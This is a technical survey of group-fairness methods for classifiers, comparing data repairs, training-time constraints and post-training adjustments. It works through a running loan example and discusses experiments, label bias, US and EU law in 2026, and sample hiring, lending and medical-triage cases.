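Adjusting for equalized odds alone widened the precision gap on both data sets. Controlling all four gaps lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the average precision gap was still 0.07. Jiang and Dobriban count this as meeting the limit of 0.05 because it is within two standard deviations. The loss of accuracy comes from enforcing predictive parity together with the other three limits, which conflict with it. A flaw in the algorithm probably doesn't explain the loss, since a comparison method with access to the test data was at most one percentage point more accurate.

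### Deferring some decisions

Canetti and colleagues suggest letting a classifier defer some cases, for example to a judge or a more expensive test. In one version, each group has two thresholds, and the classifier defers everyone whose score falls between them. If the groups share the same score values, this can equalize both precision and the share of rejected people who are truly negative across groups.

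Another version defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on their score and group, so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in every group. Any group-blind rule then has equal TPR, FPR and precision across groups among the remaining people. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the groups now have equal base rates among those people.

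On the COMPAS data, the two-threshold version deferred fewer than 20% of 5,278 defendants. Equalizing the whole distribution of scores required deferring about 36% of all cases if only African-American defendants were deferred, and about 25% if only white defendants were deferred or if both groups were deferred at the same rate. Most of these deferrals involved very high or very low scores, where the classifier was most confident, because the two groups' distributions differed most there.

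We can learn little about the whole process from equal rates among the remaining people. In the loan example, the lender could send all of A's high scorers to a loan officer and accept B's high scorers, A's middle scorers and about a tenth of A's low scorers. The automated loans would satisfy predictive parity, but the loan officer alone would decide how A's high scorers were treated. Canetti and colleagues likewise write that deferring "does not fix unfairness, it only transforms it".

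### Accurate training favours calibration

Calibration within groups is a related but much easier goal. It lets a loan officer read a score of 0.56 the same way for an applicant from either group, even if precision differs between the groups.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores without any fairness constraint. If the people in B who score 0.6 repay only 40% of the time, lowering their scores to 0.4 would reduce the model's loss. A model with nearly the lowest possible loss therefore has little miscalibration left to correct. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this into a bound. For squared error,

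calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(loss − lowest possible loss)

The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the share of people in the same group with that score who are actually positive. The lowest possible loss is the lowest a score can reach using all the features and group membership.

A model that cannot use group membership may have a squared error well above that minimum. In the loan example, a group-blind model would predict 0.80, 0.48 and 0.19 for high, middle and low scorers. Its squared error is 0.011 above the minimum, so the bound allows a calibration gap of up to 0.42, but the actual gap is 0.08. On census and recidivism data, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary scores were fairly close to calibrated, even for groups that were not among the model's inputs.

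Liu and colleagues prove that accurate training also works against equalized odds, because calibration conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Calibration alone guarantees very little, since a model can achieve it by giving everyone their group's base rate as their score. Liu and colleagues conclude that people should accept calibration as a fairness criterion only where they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

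### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss and colleagues looked for a compromise that keeps scores calibrated and equalizes one kind of error. As in their graphical proof, the error for repayers is the average shortfall of their scores from 1, here 0.26 in A and 0.63 in B. Their algorithm makes predictions worse for the group with the smaller error, by replacing a random share α of its scores with the group's base rate:

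α = (B's error − A's error) / (A's error if everyone scored 0.60 − A's error)

The scores stay calibrated, because people chosen at random from A repay 60% of the time.

This cannot work in the loan example, because giving everyone in A a score of 0.60 would raise A's error only to 0.40, short of 0.63. Suppose better data raised the average score of B's repayers to 0.67, with an error of 0.33. Then α would be 0.07 / 0.14 = 1/2, and half of A's applicants would get a score of 0.60 regardless of their credit record. The gap between the two groups' defaulters would also widen, from 0.25 to 0.35.

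Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method does better if the original scores cannot be improved. They still find the method hard to defend, because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and withholds information about people at random. On income data, it equalized error rates between men and women with high incomes but widened the gap between men and women with low incomes. On heart-disease data, a weighted sum of the two error rates was already nearly equal between groups, so little had to change. On the COMPAS data, it was impossible to have both calibration and equal false positive rates. They think the most useful change there would be a better classifier for African-American defendants, built with more data or more informative features.

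Better information could help with predictive parity too. Suppose new data let the lender split B's 16 high scorers into a group of ten, nine of whom would repay, and a group of six who would all default. The most accurate classifier would then make 44 errors, with a precision of 0.77 in A and 0.90 in B. The lender could equalize precision by also accepting about a tenth of B's middle scorers, which would add about one error. With the original credit score, equalizing precision added 27.

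## What do side-by-side experiments show?

Two large comparisons of fairness methods reached different conclusions about adjusting a model after training. Islam and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy more than the alternatives did. Cruz and Hardt found that no other method they tried did better. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies set up their comparisons.

### Thirteen methods on three data sets

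Islam and colleagues ran 18 variants of their 13 methods on the census income, COMPAS and German credit data. They combined every data repair and every post-training adjustment with logistic regression.

| Stage | Methods | Variants | What the variants try to equalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 7 | Acceptance rates (3), causal criteria (4) |
| During training | 5 | 8 | Acceptance rates (3), TPR and FPR (3), FPR alone (1), precision (1) |
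| After training | 3 | 3 | Acceptance rates (1), TPR and FPR (1), TPR alone (1) |

None of the data repairs targeted equalized odds, so the study cannot show how well a repair designed for it would do.

Islam and colleagues measured correctness by accuracy, precision, TPR and the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR. Three of their five fairness measures compare acceptance rates, TPR and FPR between groups. The fourth is the share of people whose prediction would change if only their recorded group changed, and the fifth estimates the causal effect of group on the prediction. One training-time method aimed for predictive parity, but they measured precision only for everyone together, not for each group, so they did not test whether the method achieved it.

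Every method improved the criterion it targeted, but its effect on the others was unpredictable. The loss of accuracy depended partly on how far an ordinary model was from meeting the targeted criterion. On the census data, plain logistic regression had similar error rates for men and women but very different acceptance rates. Methods that equalized acceptance rates generally lost much more accuracy there than training-time methods that equalized error rates. A lender can therefore measure the gaps in its existing model to estimate roughly how much accuracy it would lose by enforcing a criterion.

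The results of data repairs varied noticeably with the model trained afterwards, while the results of post-training adjustments varied only slightly between models. Islam and colleagues tested this on the census data with logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network. The results they highlight cover accuracy, acceptance rates and causal effects, so they add little to what the two lenders showed about error rates.

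Those adjustments were also generally the fastest methods, and extra features did not slow them down. But they were on average 2 to 5% less accurate than earlier-stage methods with the same target. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the adjustments happening too late to use most of the information about each person.

The adjustments were the most robust to bad data. Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS training data in three ways: they swapped people's ages and prior conviction counts, distorted both features, or deleted some race and label values and filled them in by a standard method. The errors affected 50% of African-Americans and 10% of everyone else. For each method, the study reports results for the type of corruption that did the most damage.

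| Methods | Typical loss on the targeted fairness measure |
|---|---|
| Before or during training, targeting acceptance rates | Within about 5% |
| During training, targeting error rates | 8 to 20% |
| After training | 5 to 10% |

Islam and colleagues suggest that bad data did less harm to methods that target acceptance rates because these methods push the classifier towards proportions that stay the same however bad the data are. Methods that target error rates rely on knowing which predictions are correct. The adjustments were barely affected by errors in the features, which they never use, and deteriorated most when races and labels were missing.

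### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 tests on six data sets. Five come from the American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment, and the sixth is a survey of medical spending. The protected attribute was race, and they ran each census task once with four groups and once with two.

Cruz and Hardt started with four ordinary learners (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and combined them with five fairness methods where the software allowed it. Two of the methods repair the data: the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, and a "correlation remover" that removes linear correlation between the features and the group. The other three work during training: the reductions approach, its grid-search version, and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting. They trained each of the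 20 combinations with 50 random choices of settings, so each test used 1,000 models.

A fair model and an ordinary one are hard to compare directly, because one usually has smaller gaps and the other higher accuracy. Cruz and Hardt's solution, which they call unprocessing, is to remove the effect of fairness on a model's cut-offs and see how good its scores are. The whole test works like this:

1. Take a trained model, whether or not it was trained for fairness, and look at its scores instead of its decisions.
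2. Choose a cut-off for each group that makes the decisions as accurate as possible on validation data, ignoring fairness. This is the unprocessing step.
3. Repeat this for all 1,000 models and keep the one with the highest accuracy.
4. Choose new cut-offs for that model's scores, this time limiting the gaps in TPR and FPR. Start with a limit of 0 and raise it in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results on test data with the original 1,000 models.

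On every task, a single model with different cut-offs matched or beat the accuracy of every fairness method's models at the same gap in error rates, within the margin of error. The experiments therefore give no evidence that any of these methods found a better way to trade accuracy for equal error rates.

Before any adjustment, the reductions approach and FairGBM offered the best trade-offs among the fairness methods. Both data repairs did poorly. The prototypes could bring the groups' error rates close together, but only with a large loss of accuracy. However, neither repair was designed for equalized odds, and the study did not include methods that choose weights to bring error rates closer together, such as FairBalance.

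Fairness methods can still be useful during training. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the model that won step 3 had been trained with one, the correlation remover in two cases and grid search in the other. Cruz and Hardt think extra computation may explain why some fairness methods produced unusually accurate models. The reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt advise starting from the most accurate model available, however it was produced.

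Some of the tests also left little for any method to fix. With only White and Black respondents, the most accurate model's gap in error rates was below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks and below 0.01 on two. The medical data set was much smaller than the census ones, and its results had wide margins of error. The winning cut-offs also differ by group, so a lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's group cannot adopt them.

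### Why the accuracy results differ

Cruz and Hardt blame two common mistakes for making post-training adjustment look worse than it is.

Experiments can mislead when they compare exact equality with approximate equality. Most training-time methods leave some gap between groups, while the standard adjustment removes it completely. In the loan example, an exact adjustment makes 71 errors in 200. A rival method that leaves gaps of 0.10 in TPR and FPR could make only 61 and would look 5 percentage points more accurate. But the adjustment also makes 61 errors if it is allowed the same gaps.

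The other mistake is comparing methods built on different models. Suppose the rival method uses a model that separates B's six riskiest high scorers from the other ten, as in the earlier example of better data. With these better scores, satisfying equalized odds exactly results in about 62 errors instead of 71. The reduction comes from the better prediction model, since adjusting that model's scores would give the same 62 errors, but the comparison would make the rival's fairness method look better.

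Both problems could affect the results of Islam and colleagues. They adjusted only logistic regression, while the training-time methods used their own learning procedures. They also did not compare methods at equal gaps. In addition, they applied the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues to a model's yes-or-no decisions, whereas Cruz and Hardt applied it to scores. In the loan example, adjusting decisions instead of scores raises the number of errors from 71 to about 76, an increase of 2.5 percentage points in the error rate.

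We still can't say how much of the 2 to 5% these differences explain. The two studies' main comparisons have no data set in common and share only one method, the adjustment itself. Cruz and Hardt left out the COMPAS and German data because of quality problems. Islam and colleagues' average also includes adjustments for demographic parity and equal opportunity, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. The German data has only 1,000 records, so a model's scores there may be far from the true probabilities, in which case the theory does not guarantee that adjusting them is close to optimal.

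*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) later used the same three data sets as Islam and colleagues to test a method that learns a correction to add to an existing model's predictions. The method's trade-off between fairness and accuracy was almost identical to that of adversarial training, so on these data, adjusting for fairness after training does not have to reduce accuracy more than doing so during training.

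### A proof that pre-processing is better

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021) prove in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* that pre-processing can outperform post-processing under equalized odds. They use "pre-processing" in an unusual sense, to mean putting a module in front of an already trained classifier to change each new person's features before the classifier receives them. They do not repair the training data or retrain the classifier, so their result need not contradict Cruz and Hardt.

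One proof shows that a module that changes people's features before they reach the classifier can reproduce any post-processing rule if and only if the classifier always accepts people with one set of features and always rejects people with another. To turn a rejection into an acceptance, the module replaces the person's features with ones the classifier always accepts.

The module can also do things that the post-processor can't, because it receives a person's features and group, while the post-processor receives only the original decision and the group. Suppose a group-blind lender accepts only high scorers and makes 56 errors. The module could present group A's middle scorers to the lender as high scorers, which would reduce the errors to 50. The post-processor can't separate these people from A's low scorers, because the lender rejected both.

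This is an advantage over adjusting decisions, but not necessarily over adjusting scores. Someone who can see the credit score can accept A's middle scorers without any module. If the scores are the true probabilities given the features and the group, Hardt and colleagues' optimality result implies that no module can do better than an adjusted score under equalized odds.

Khodadadian and colleagues also claim that, under mild conditions, the most accurate module leaves less discrimination than the most accurate post-processor, but this is not always true as stated. Suppose two groups each have 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, and a classifier accepts high and middle scorers. It accepts 44 repayers and 18 defaulters in the first group, and 43 and 17 in the second, so the gaps in TPR and FPR are both 0.02. The middle scorers are 14 repayers and 16 defaulters in the first group, and 17 repayers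 and 15 defaulters in the second. The most accurate module causes the first group's middle scorers to be rejected, which reduces errors by two but widens the TPR gap to 0.26 and the FPR gap to 0.30. The most accurate post-processor changes no decisions, so both gaps stay at 0.02.

### Newer tests on tabular data

Narla tested one post-training tool, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations based on seven data sets. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups in TPR or FPR, before and after adjusting for equalized odds:

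| Data and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, by race | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Census income, by race | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Student grades, by sex | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |
| Medical spending, by race | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Farm loans, by business type | 0.005 → 0.047 | Not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |

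The gap shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations of evaluation and learner and grew in the other 6. It grew in 4 of the 7 cases where it started below 0.1, but in only 2 of the 14 where it started higher. A lender whose model already has nearly equal error rates may therefore make them less equal by adjusting the model.

Both failures that started with a large gap involved random forests. Narla had chosen the cut-offs on the same records that trained the models. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to how it will score new people. He checked this explanation using cut-offs meant to achieve demographic parity. On the student data, cut-offs chosen on training records increased the forest's gap in acceptance rates from 0.235 to 0.363, while cut-offs chosen on separate records reduced it to 0.007.

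Very small groups distorted some of the other results. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one different decision can greatly change the error rate of a group that small. Gradient boosting started with a gap of 1.000 on these data, but the gap was 0.296 among groups of at least 30 people.

*Where to Intervene?* compared eight methods from all three stages on four data sets, using models trained on privacy-protected synthetic records. It scored each model from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst possible) by combining its shortfall in accuracy or F1 score with its gap in TPR or acceptance rates. In 11,088 matched runs, the best post-training method beat the best data repair 72.8% of the time and the best training-time method 79.2% of the time.

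The average margins were small, at 0.020 and 0.029. The benchmark did not measure FPR, so it did not fully test equalized odds. Reweighing was the most reliable of the data repairs, but it helped more with acceptance rates than with TPR. The post-training methods had the advantage of using real records to set their adjustments, but they still outperformed the data repairs when those records were also privacy-protected.

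Neither of these studies measured precision gaps, so their results provide no evidence about predictive parity. Jiang and Dobriban did measure precision gaps in their experiments, along with gaps in acceptance rate, TPR and FPR.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces FairPrep, a tool for testing data repairs. It trains one model on the original data set and another on the repaired version, then evaluates both at many cut-offs. This should make it easier to tell whether a repair improved the model's scores or only moved its decisions along the same trade-off.

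### Text, images and language models

Both large comparisons used only tabular data. Cruz and Hardt suspect that adjustment did so well because methods such as gradient boosting give scores close to the true probabilities on such data. They left images and text to future work.

Many companies let customers see a large language model's output but not retrain the model. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) build a fair classifier from such a model by asking it two kinds of question. To predict income, for example, they ask how likely a person is to earn more than $50,000, and how likely the person is to be of each race if they do or do not earn that much. They correct these probabilities using labelled examples and feed them into a small fair classifier. The finished system can classify a new person without being told their race.

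Xian and colleagues tested this approach on three tabular and two text data sets with four language models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. For the small classifier, they used either reductions, another training-time method or Xian and Zhao's post-training adjustment. With few labelled examples, their approach outperformed fair classifiers trained on the language model's internal representations or directly on the tabular data. They explain that a classifier with only a few probabilities as inputs needs less data. Although the language model stays fixed, two of the three fairness algorithms are training-time methods, so the experiment does not show that post-training adjustment is better for text.

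Asking a language model to be fair gives much less control. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested this on decisions about whether online comments are toxic. One prompt was a request to be as fair as possible, another mentioned comments about religion, and a third mentioned comments about Judaism or Jewish people. Unlike the other remedies in the study, these prompts have no setting that trades fairness against performance. The model also classifies one comment at a time, while equal error rates depend on many decisions together.

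The evidence is less encouraging for images. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image tasks in which fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making performance worse for all of them. It also cites a study of image and text tasks in which fairness methods harmed the best-served group without helping the worst-served one, as degrading A's credit scores did in the loan example.

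## How should an application settle the criterion and then the method?

The criterion comes first, because it determines which methods can work. Choosing it means deciding whom the classifier's mistakes would hurt most.

### Who each criterion protects

| Criterion | Whom it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A group that should have equal access to a benefit | Whether the right members of the group get it |
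| Equal opportunity | Truly positive people whom the classifier might reject | How it treats truly negative people |
| Equalized odds | Both truly positive and truly negative people | How reliable a positive decision is in each group |
| Predictive parity | Users who act on a positive decision | How many qualified people it rejects |

Developers should check what "positive" means before using this table. In lending, a positive decision is a loan, so equal opportunity protects people who would repay. In the COMPAS data, a positive prediction means a high risk of reoffending. Equal opportunity would then make reoffenders in each group equally likely to be rated high-risk, but it would not protect people wrongly rated high-risk. Protecting them requires equal false positive rates.

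Predictive parity matters most to someone like an investor who buys approved loans at one price for both groups. It does much less for applicants, since the lender in the loan example could equalize precision without making any more loans to group B.

Enforcing one criterion and monitoring the others is usually best. Islam and colleagues advise against enforcing several together because doing so can leave a classifier with no predictive value. They also warn that balancing statistics between groups can make causal forms of discrimination worse. Causal criteria offer stronger guarantees, but only if the people using them know enough about how the data was generated.

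### Can the recorded label be trusted?

Every criterion in the table except demographic parity compares decisions with recorded labels. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask which constraints can lead a learner to the right classifier when those labels are biased. They assume that the two groups have equal true base rates, and that the most accurate classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both.

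Suppose an employer has records of 600 men and 200 women, and half of each group did well in the job. The most accurate classifier accepts half of each group and is right about 90% of the people it accepts and 90% of those it rejects. But a biased manager recorded half of the women who did well as having done badly:

| | Recorded as good | Recorded as poor |
|---|---|---|
| Men the best classifier accepts | 270 | 30 |
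| Men it rejects | 30 | 270 |
| Women it accepts | 45 | 55 |
| Women it rejects | 5 | 95 |

An ordinary learner would reject every woman, because this produces 50 errors on the women's records, compared with 60 for the best classifier. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a learner that rejected every woman would also have to reject every man, which would raise its errors on men from 60 to 300. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records, since it accepts 90% of the people recorded as good in each group. The manager's mistakes do not change this rate because they affected good workers at random.

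Equalized odds rules out the best classifier. When that classifier accepts women whom the manager mislabelled, they count as false positives, so its recorded FPR is 0.37 for women and 0.10 for men. Reweighting works here because tripling the weight of women recorded as good gives women the same balance of labels as men, and the learner then accepts the right women.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample relies on missing records, not false labels. False labels do not change how many people the best classifier accepts, which is still half of each group. Demographic parity therefore allows the best classifier, and it prevents the learner from rejecting every woman just as equal opportunity does. Both constraints recover the best classifier from mislabelled data if

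(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate and ν is the share of the group's positive labels that became negative. In the example, the left side is 0.575.

The answer changes if good women are missing from the records instead of mislabelled:

| Can it recover the best classifier? | Mislabelled | Missing | Both |
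|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | Yes | No | No |

For the three constraints, "yes" also requires that the labels not be too noisy and the disadvantaged group not be too large. Reweighting can fail when some records are missing and some labels are wrong, because the two faults can cancel out in the totals. Suppose 60 of 240 women did well. If two-thirds of the records for the other 180 disappear and the manager mislabels half of the 60 who did well, the data show 30 of 120 women doing well. The share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing and the 30 wrong labels remain.

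These results assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested an equalized-odds constraint in simulations with missing records. Even simple regression models needed a lot of data to recover. With smaller data sets and mild or moderate bias, the constraint did no better than ordinary training. The theory also does not apply if the true base rates differ.

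Developers usually cannot tell from the records alone whether labels are false, records are missing or the groups really differ. They need outside evidence, such as a second assessment of a random sample by people who do not know the first result. If the labels turn out to be poor, collecting better ones is more useful than equalizing error rates measured against the old ones.

### The case against equalizing error rates

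In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues object to requiring equal error rates even when the labels are correct. They argue that a decision-maker who knows each person's risk serves the public best by applying one cut-off to everyone. Error rates will then often differ between groups, because they depend on both the cut-off and how risk is spread within each group.

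This can happen even with equal base rates. Suppose half of one group has a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 10% chance, while in a second group the chances are 60% and 40%. A lender that accepts everyone above 50% has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in the first group, and 0.60 and 0.40 in the second. To give the first group the same error rates as the second, the lender would have to refuse three-eighths of the people with a 90% chance and accept three-eighths of those with a 10% chance, without benefiting anyone in the second group.

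Error rates can also change when the decisions for existing applicants stay the same. If 100 people with low scores who were certain to default joined group B in the loan example, and the lender rejected them all, B's FPR would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, but the original applicants would be no better off.

The objection is strongest when the score is accurate and the decision distributes something scarce. It is weaker when the score is poor for one group because nobody collected the right information about its members. A single cut-off then rejects qualified members of that group because the lender knows too little about them. The gap in error rates is still worth measuring, even if the lender decides not to equalize the rates, because it can show where better data would help.

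### What each stage can guarantee

The guarantees below assume that the labels are correct and that new people come from the same population as the data. An "exact" guarantee holds exactly for the population, but with limited data, sampling error will still leave some gap.

| Criterion | Data repair | Training-time constraint | Post-training adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Exact for every later classifier if the repaired features are independent of group, new people's features go through the same repair and the classifier uses nothing else | Within a chosen tolerance, if the learner can minimize weighted errors | Exact with a separate rule for each group |
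| Equal opportunity | Exact on the same terms, but with independence only among truly positive people. Weights alone can work for an ideal learner with finely graded scores | Within a chosen tolerance, on the same condition | Exact with one cut-off per group if scores are finely graded |
| Equalized odds | Exact on the same terms, but with independence among people who share a true label. Weights alone work only in special cases | Within a chosen tolerance, often with a randomized classifier | Exact, usually with some random decisions |
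| Predictive parity | No guarantee for every later classifier if base rates differ | Within a chosen tolerance, if probability estimates are accurate and a useful solution exists | Exact with group cut-offs if the groups can reach a common precision |

### From the table to a method

An organization's choice of method is usually limited most by which parts of the system it controls. An agency that only publishes data can only repair that data, and a lender that buys a finished score can only adjust how it uses the score. A lender that trains its own model can intervene at any stage. It could also intervene at several stages, but Islam and colleagues caution that this can reduce accuracy substantially, takes longer and requires access to the whole process.

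The lender next settles whether the classifier may use group membership in its decisions. If it may, separate cut-offs for each group are usually the simplest way to equalize error rates. If not, the lender can use a training-time constraint or an adjustment that predicts the group, but either may lead to more errors. In the loan example, equalized odds led to 71 errors with group membership and about 82 without it. Some data repairs, including the quantile repair and the degraded credit score, also need each new applicant's group.

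The method also has to keep working when the model changes. Cut-offs and tuned weights are specific to one model, so they can stop working when a vendor updates it. Any later classifier can use a repaired representation, but Islam and colleagues recommend retuning each model's settings on the repaired data, because settings that suit the original data may work badly.

Changes in the population affect the criteria differently. If only base rates change, equal error rates stay equal, but acceptance rates and precision change. If the mix of applicants changes but people with the same features remain as likely to repay as before, a score that gives each person's true chance of repaying stays calibrated, but its error rates may change. A lender should therefore ask which change is more likely before relying on past tests.

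Finally, someone has to be able to check whether the system meets the criterion. Measuring acceptance rates requires only the decisions and each person's group. Measuring precision also requires outcomes for accepted people, and measuring TPR and FPR requires outcomes for rejected people too. If nobody can obtain outcomes for rejected people, nobody can verify equalized odds, however good the method is.

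### The law in late 2026

US employment law has long relied on selection rates. The 80 percent rule that the quantile repair was designed to meet comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Gaps within the rule's limit can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and gaps beyond it may not count if they are based on small numbers. An employer can defend a gap by showing that the procedure is valid for the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

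The statute limits the methods available. *Unlawful employment practices* (U.S. Code, 1995) bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991, after the US Employment Service converted scores on an aptitude test into percentile ranks within racial groups. The ban plainly covers group-specific cut-offs for such tests. It also seems to cover the quantile repair, which adjusts a new applicant's score according to their group. Reweighing changes only the training data, so the ban's wording does not clearly cover it.

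Federal enforcement has moved sharply away from disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices for their unequal effects without proof of intent. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to cut back on these claims. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional and that only practices with no plausible link to the job can create liability. It also says that a race-neutral action counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that reasoning, someone could challenge even reweighing or a group-blind training constraint. Islam and colleagues had already warned that changing training data may violate anti-discrimination law.

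The opinion is not a court ruling, and others dispute it. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former federal equal-employment leaders criticize the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that existing civil rights law still provides the right test for an automated screen, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

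The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the final rule for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review. The federal personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Outside employment, Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases.

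The employment statute has not changed, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims (National Law Review). Employers therefore still have reason to measure selection rates, but they may have less official data for comparison, because EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the annual reports that break workforces down by sex, race and national origin.

New York City's Local Law 144 also focuses on selection rates. Employers that use covered automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare selection or scoring rates each year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require equal error rates.

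The EU's 2024 AI Act mainly affects whether developers can get the data they need for testing. It classes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of these systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organizations that use them. Being allowed to test with sensitive data does not make it lawful to set a separate cut-off for each group.

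### A hiring screen

An employer in New York City wants to buy a résumé screen trained on managers' ratings of past employees. The ratings may be biased, and the employer will never learn how most rejected applicants would have performed, so it has no good way to check error rates. The practical criterion is demographic parity with slack, meaning each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

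Separate cut-offs would be legally dangerous, and the employer does not control training. It can ask the vendor for several versions of the screen, each using only features with a clear link to the job. It can then test how well each version predicts performance on a work sample that assessors score without knowing the applicant's name or group. Among the versions that predict about equally well, it can pick the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. This doesn't guarantee parity, but it keeps group membership out of individual decisions and gives the employer evidence that the screen is relevant to the job. If every version fails, the employer should reconsider the screen before asking the vendor for a training-time constraint, which would need legal advice.

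The employer first runs the chosen version on past applications, then records its decision on every new application before any recruiter can override it. Applicants can choose to report their sex and race in records that recruiters do not see. Suppose the screen passes 300 of 1,000 men and 190 of 800 women. The rates are 0.30 and 0.2375, and their ratio is about 0.79, just below four-fifths. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

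The ratio would be much less reliable with smaller numbers. If the screen passed 6 of 20 men and 3 of 16 women, the ratio would be 0.63, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. When a group is small, the employer should pool several months of decisions. It should also recalculate the ratio after the recruiters' decisions, since they could widen a gap that the screen had kept small. If the live screen's own ratio stays below four-fifths, the employer should stop using the screen until the vendor finds the cause.

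### Loan approval

The lender in the running example has reliable labels for people who received loans, and it trains its own model. It is most worried about refusing people who would repay, so it chooses equal opportunity. US law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, so the lender rules out separate cut-offs and considers group-blind rules:

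| Group-blind rule | TPR gap | Repayers refused | Loans to defaulters | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept high scorers | 0.30 | 45 | 11 | 56 |
| Accept high and middle scorers | 0.20 | 15 | 44 | 59 |
| Accept middle scorers and a third of high scorers | 0 | 45 | 37 | 82 |

Exact equality is a poor choice here because the lender would refuse as many repayers as under the first rule. The lender can instead allow a TPR gap of up to 0.20 in training, which leads to the second rule. This adds three errors to the unconstrained total and gives loans to 30 more repayers.

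That choice depends on the costs. The second rule also makes 33 more loans to defaulters, so it would be far too expensive if a bad loan cost six times what a good one earns. In that case, the lender would do better to look for information that identifies B's repayers more accurately, such as rent payment records, and then retrain the model.

Testing is harder than training because the lender does not see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It can estimate how many would have by giving small loans to a random sample of them. Suppose 10,000 people from B apply, with the same mix of scores as before. The second rule accepts 4,900, of whom 2,100 repay, and rejects 5,100. If the lender lends to a random 500 of those rejected and 88 repay, then about 900 of the 5,100 would have repaid. The estimated TPR is 2,100 / (2,100 + 900) = 0.70, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

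Running the same test in A completes the comparison. Testing is expensive, since about 410 of the 500 small loans in B would default, but without it the lender could only guess at the TPR. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so the lender may have to estimate applicants' groups, which adds another source of error.

The lender needs to keep the test loans separate from the model's acceptances. It should calculate TPR from the deployed model's decision on each applicant, once enough time has passed to see who repaid. In the meantime, it can watch acceptance rates and early defaults for signs that the population has changed.

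### Medical triage

A hospital wants to flag patients who may need extra care for a nurse to review. Its first model predicts health costs, because the hospital has complete billing records. But minority patients with poorer access to care may have lower costs than equally sick majority patients, so costs are a biased measure of need. Akpinar and colleagues use a similar example to show how equalized odds can hide this problem.

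Suppose 100 patients in each group need extra care, and 80 of them have high costs in the majority group but only 50 in the minority group. A model that flags 90% of high-cost patients and 10% of low-cost patients in both groups satisfies equalized odds for costs. But it flags 74 of the majority patients who need extra care and only 50 of the minority patients who do.

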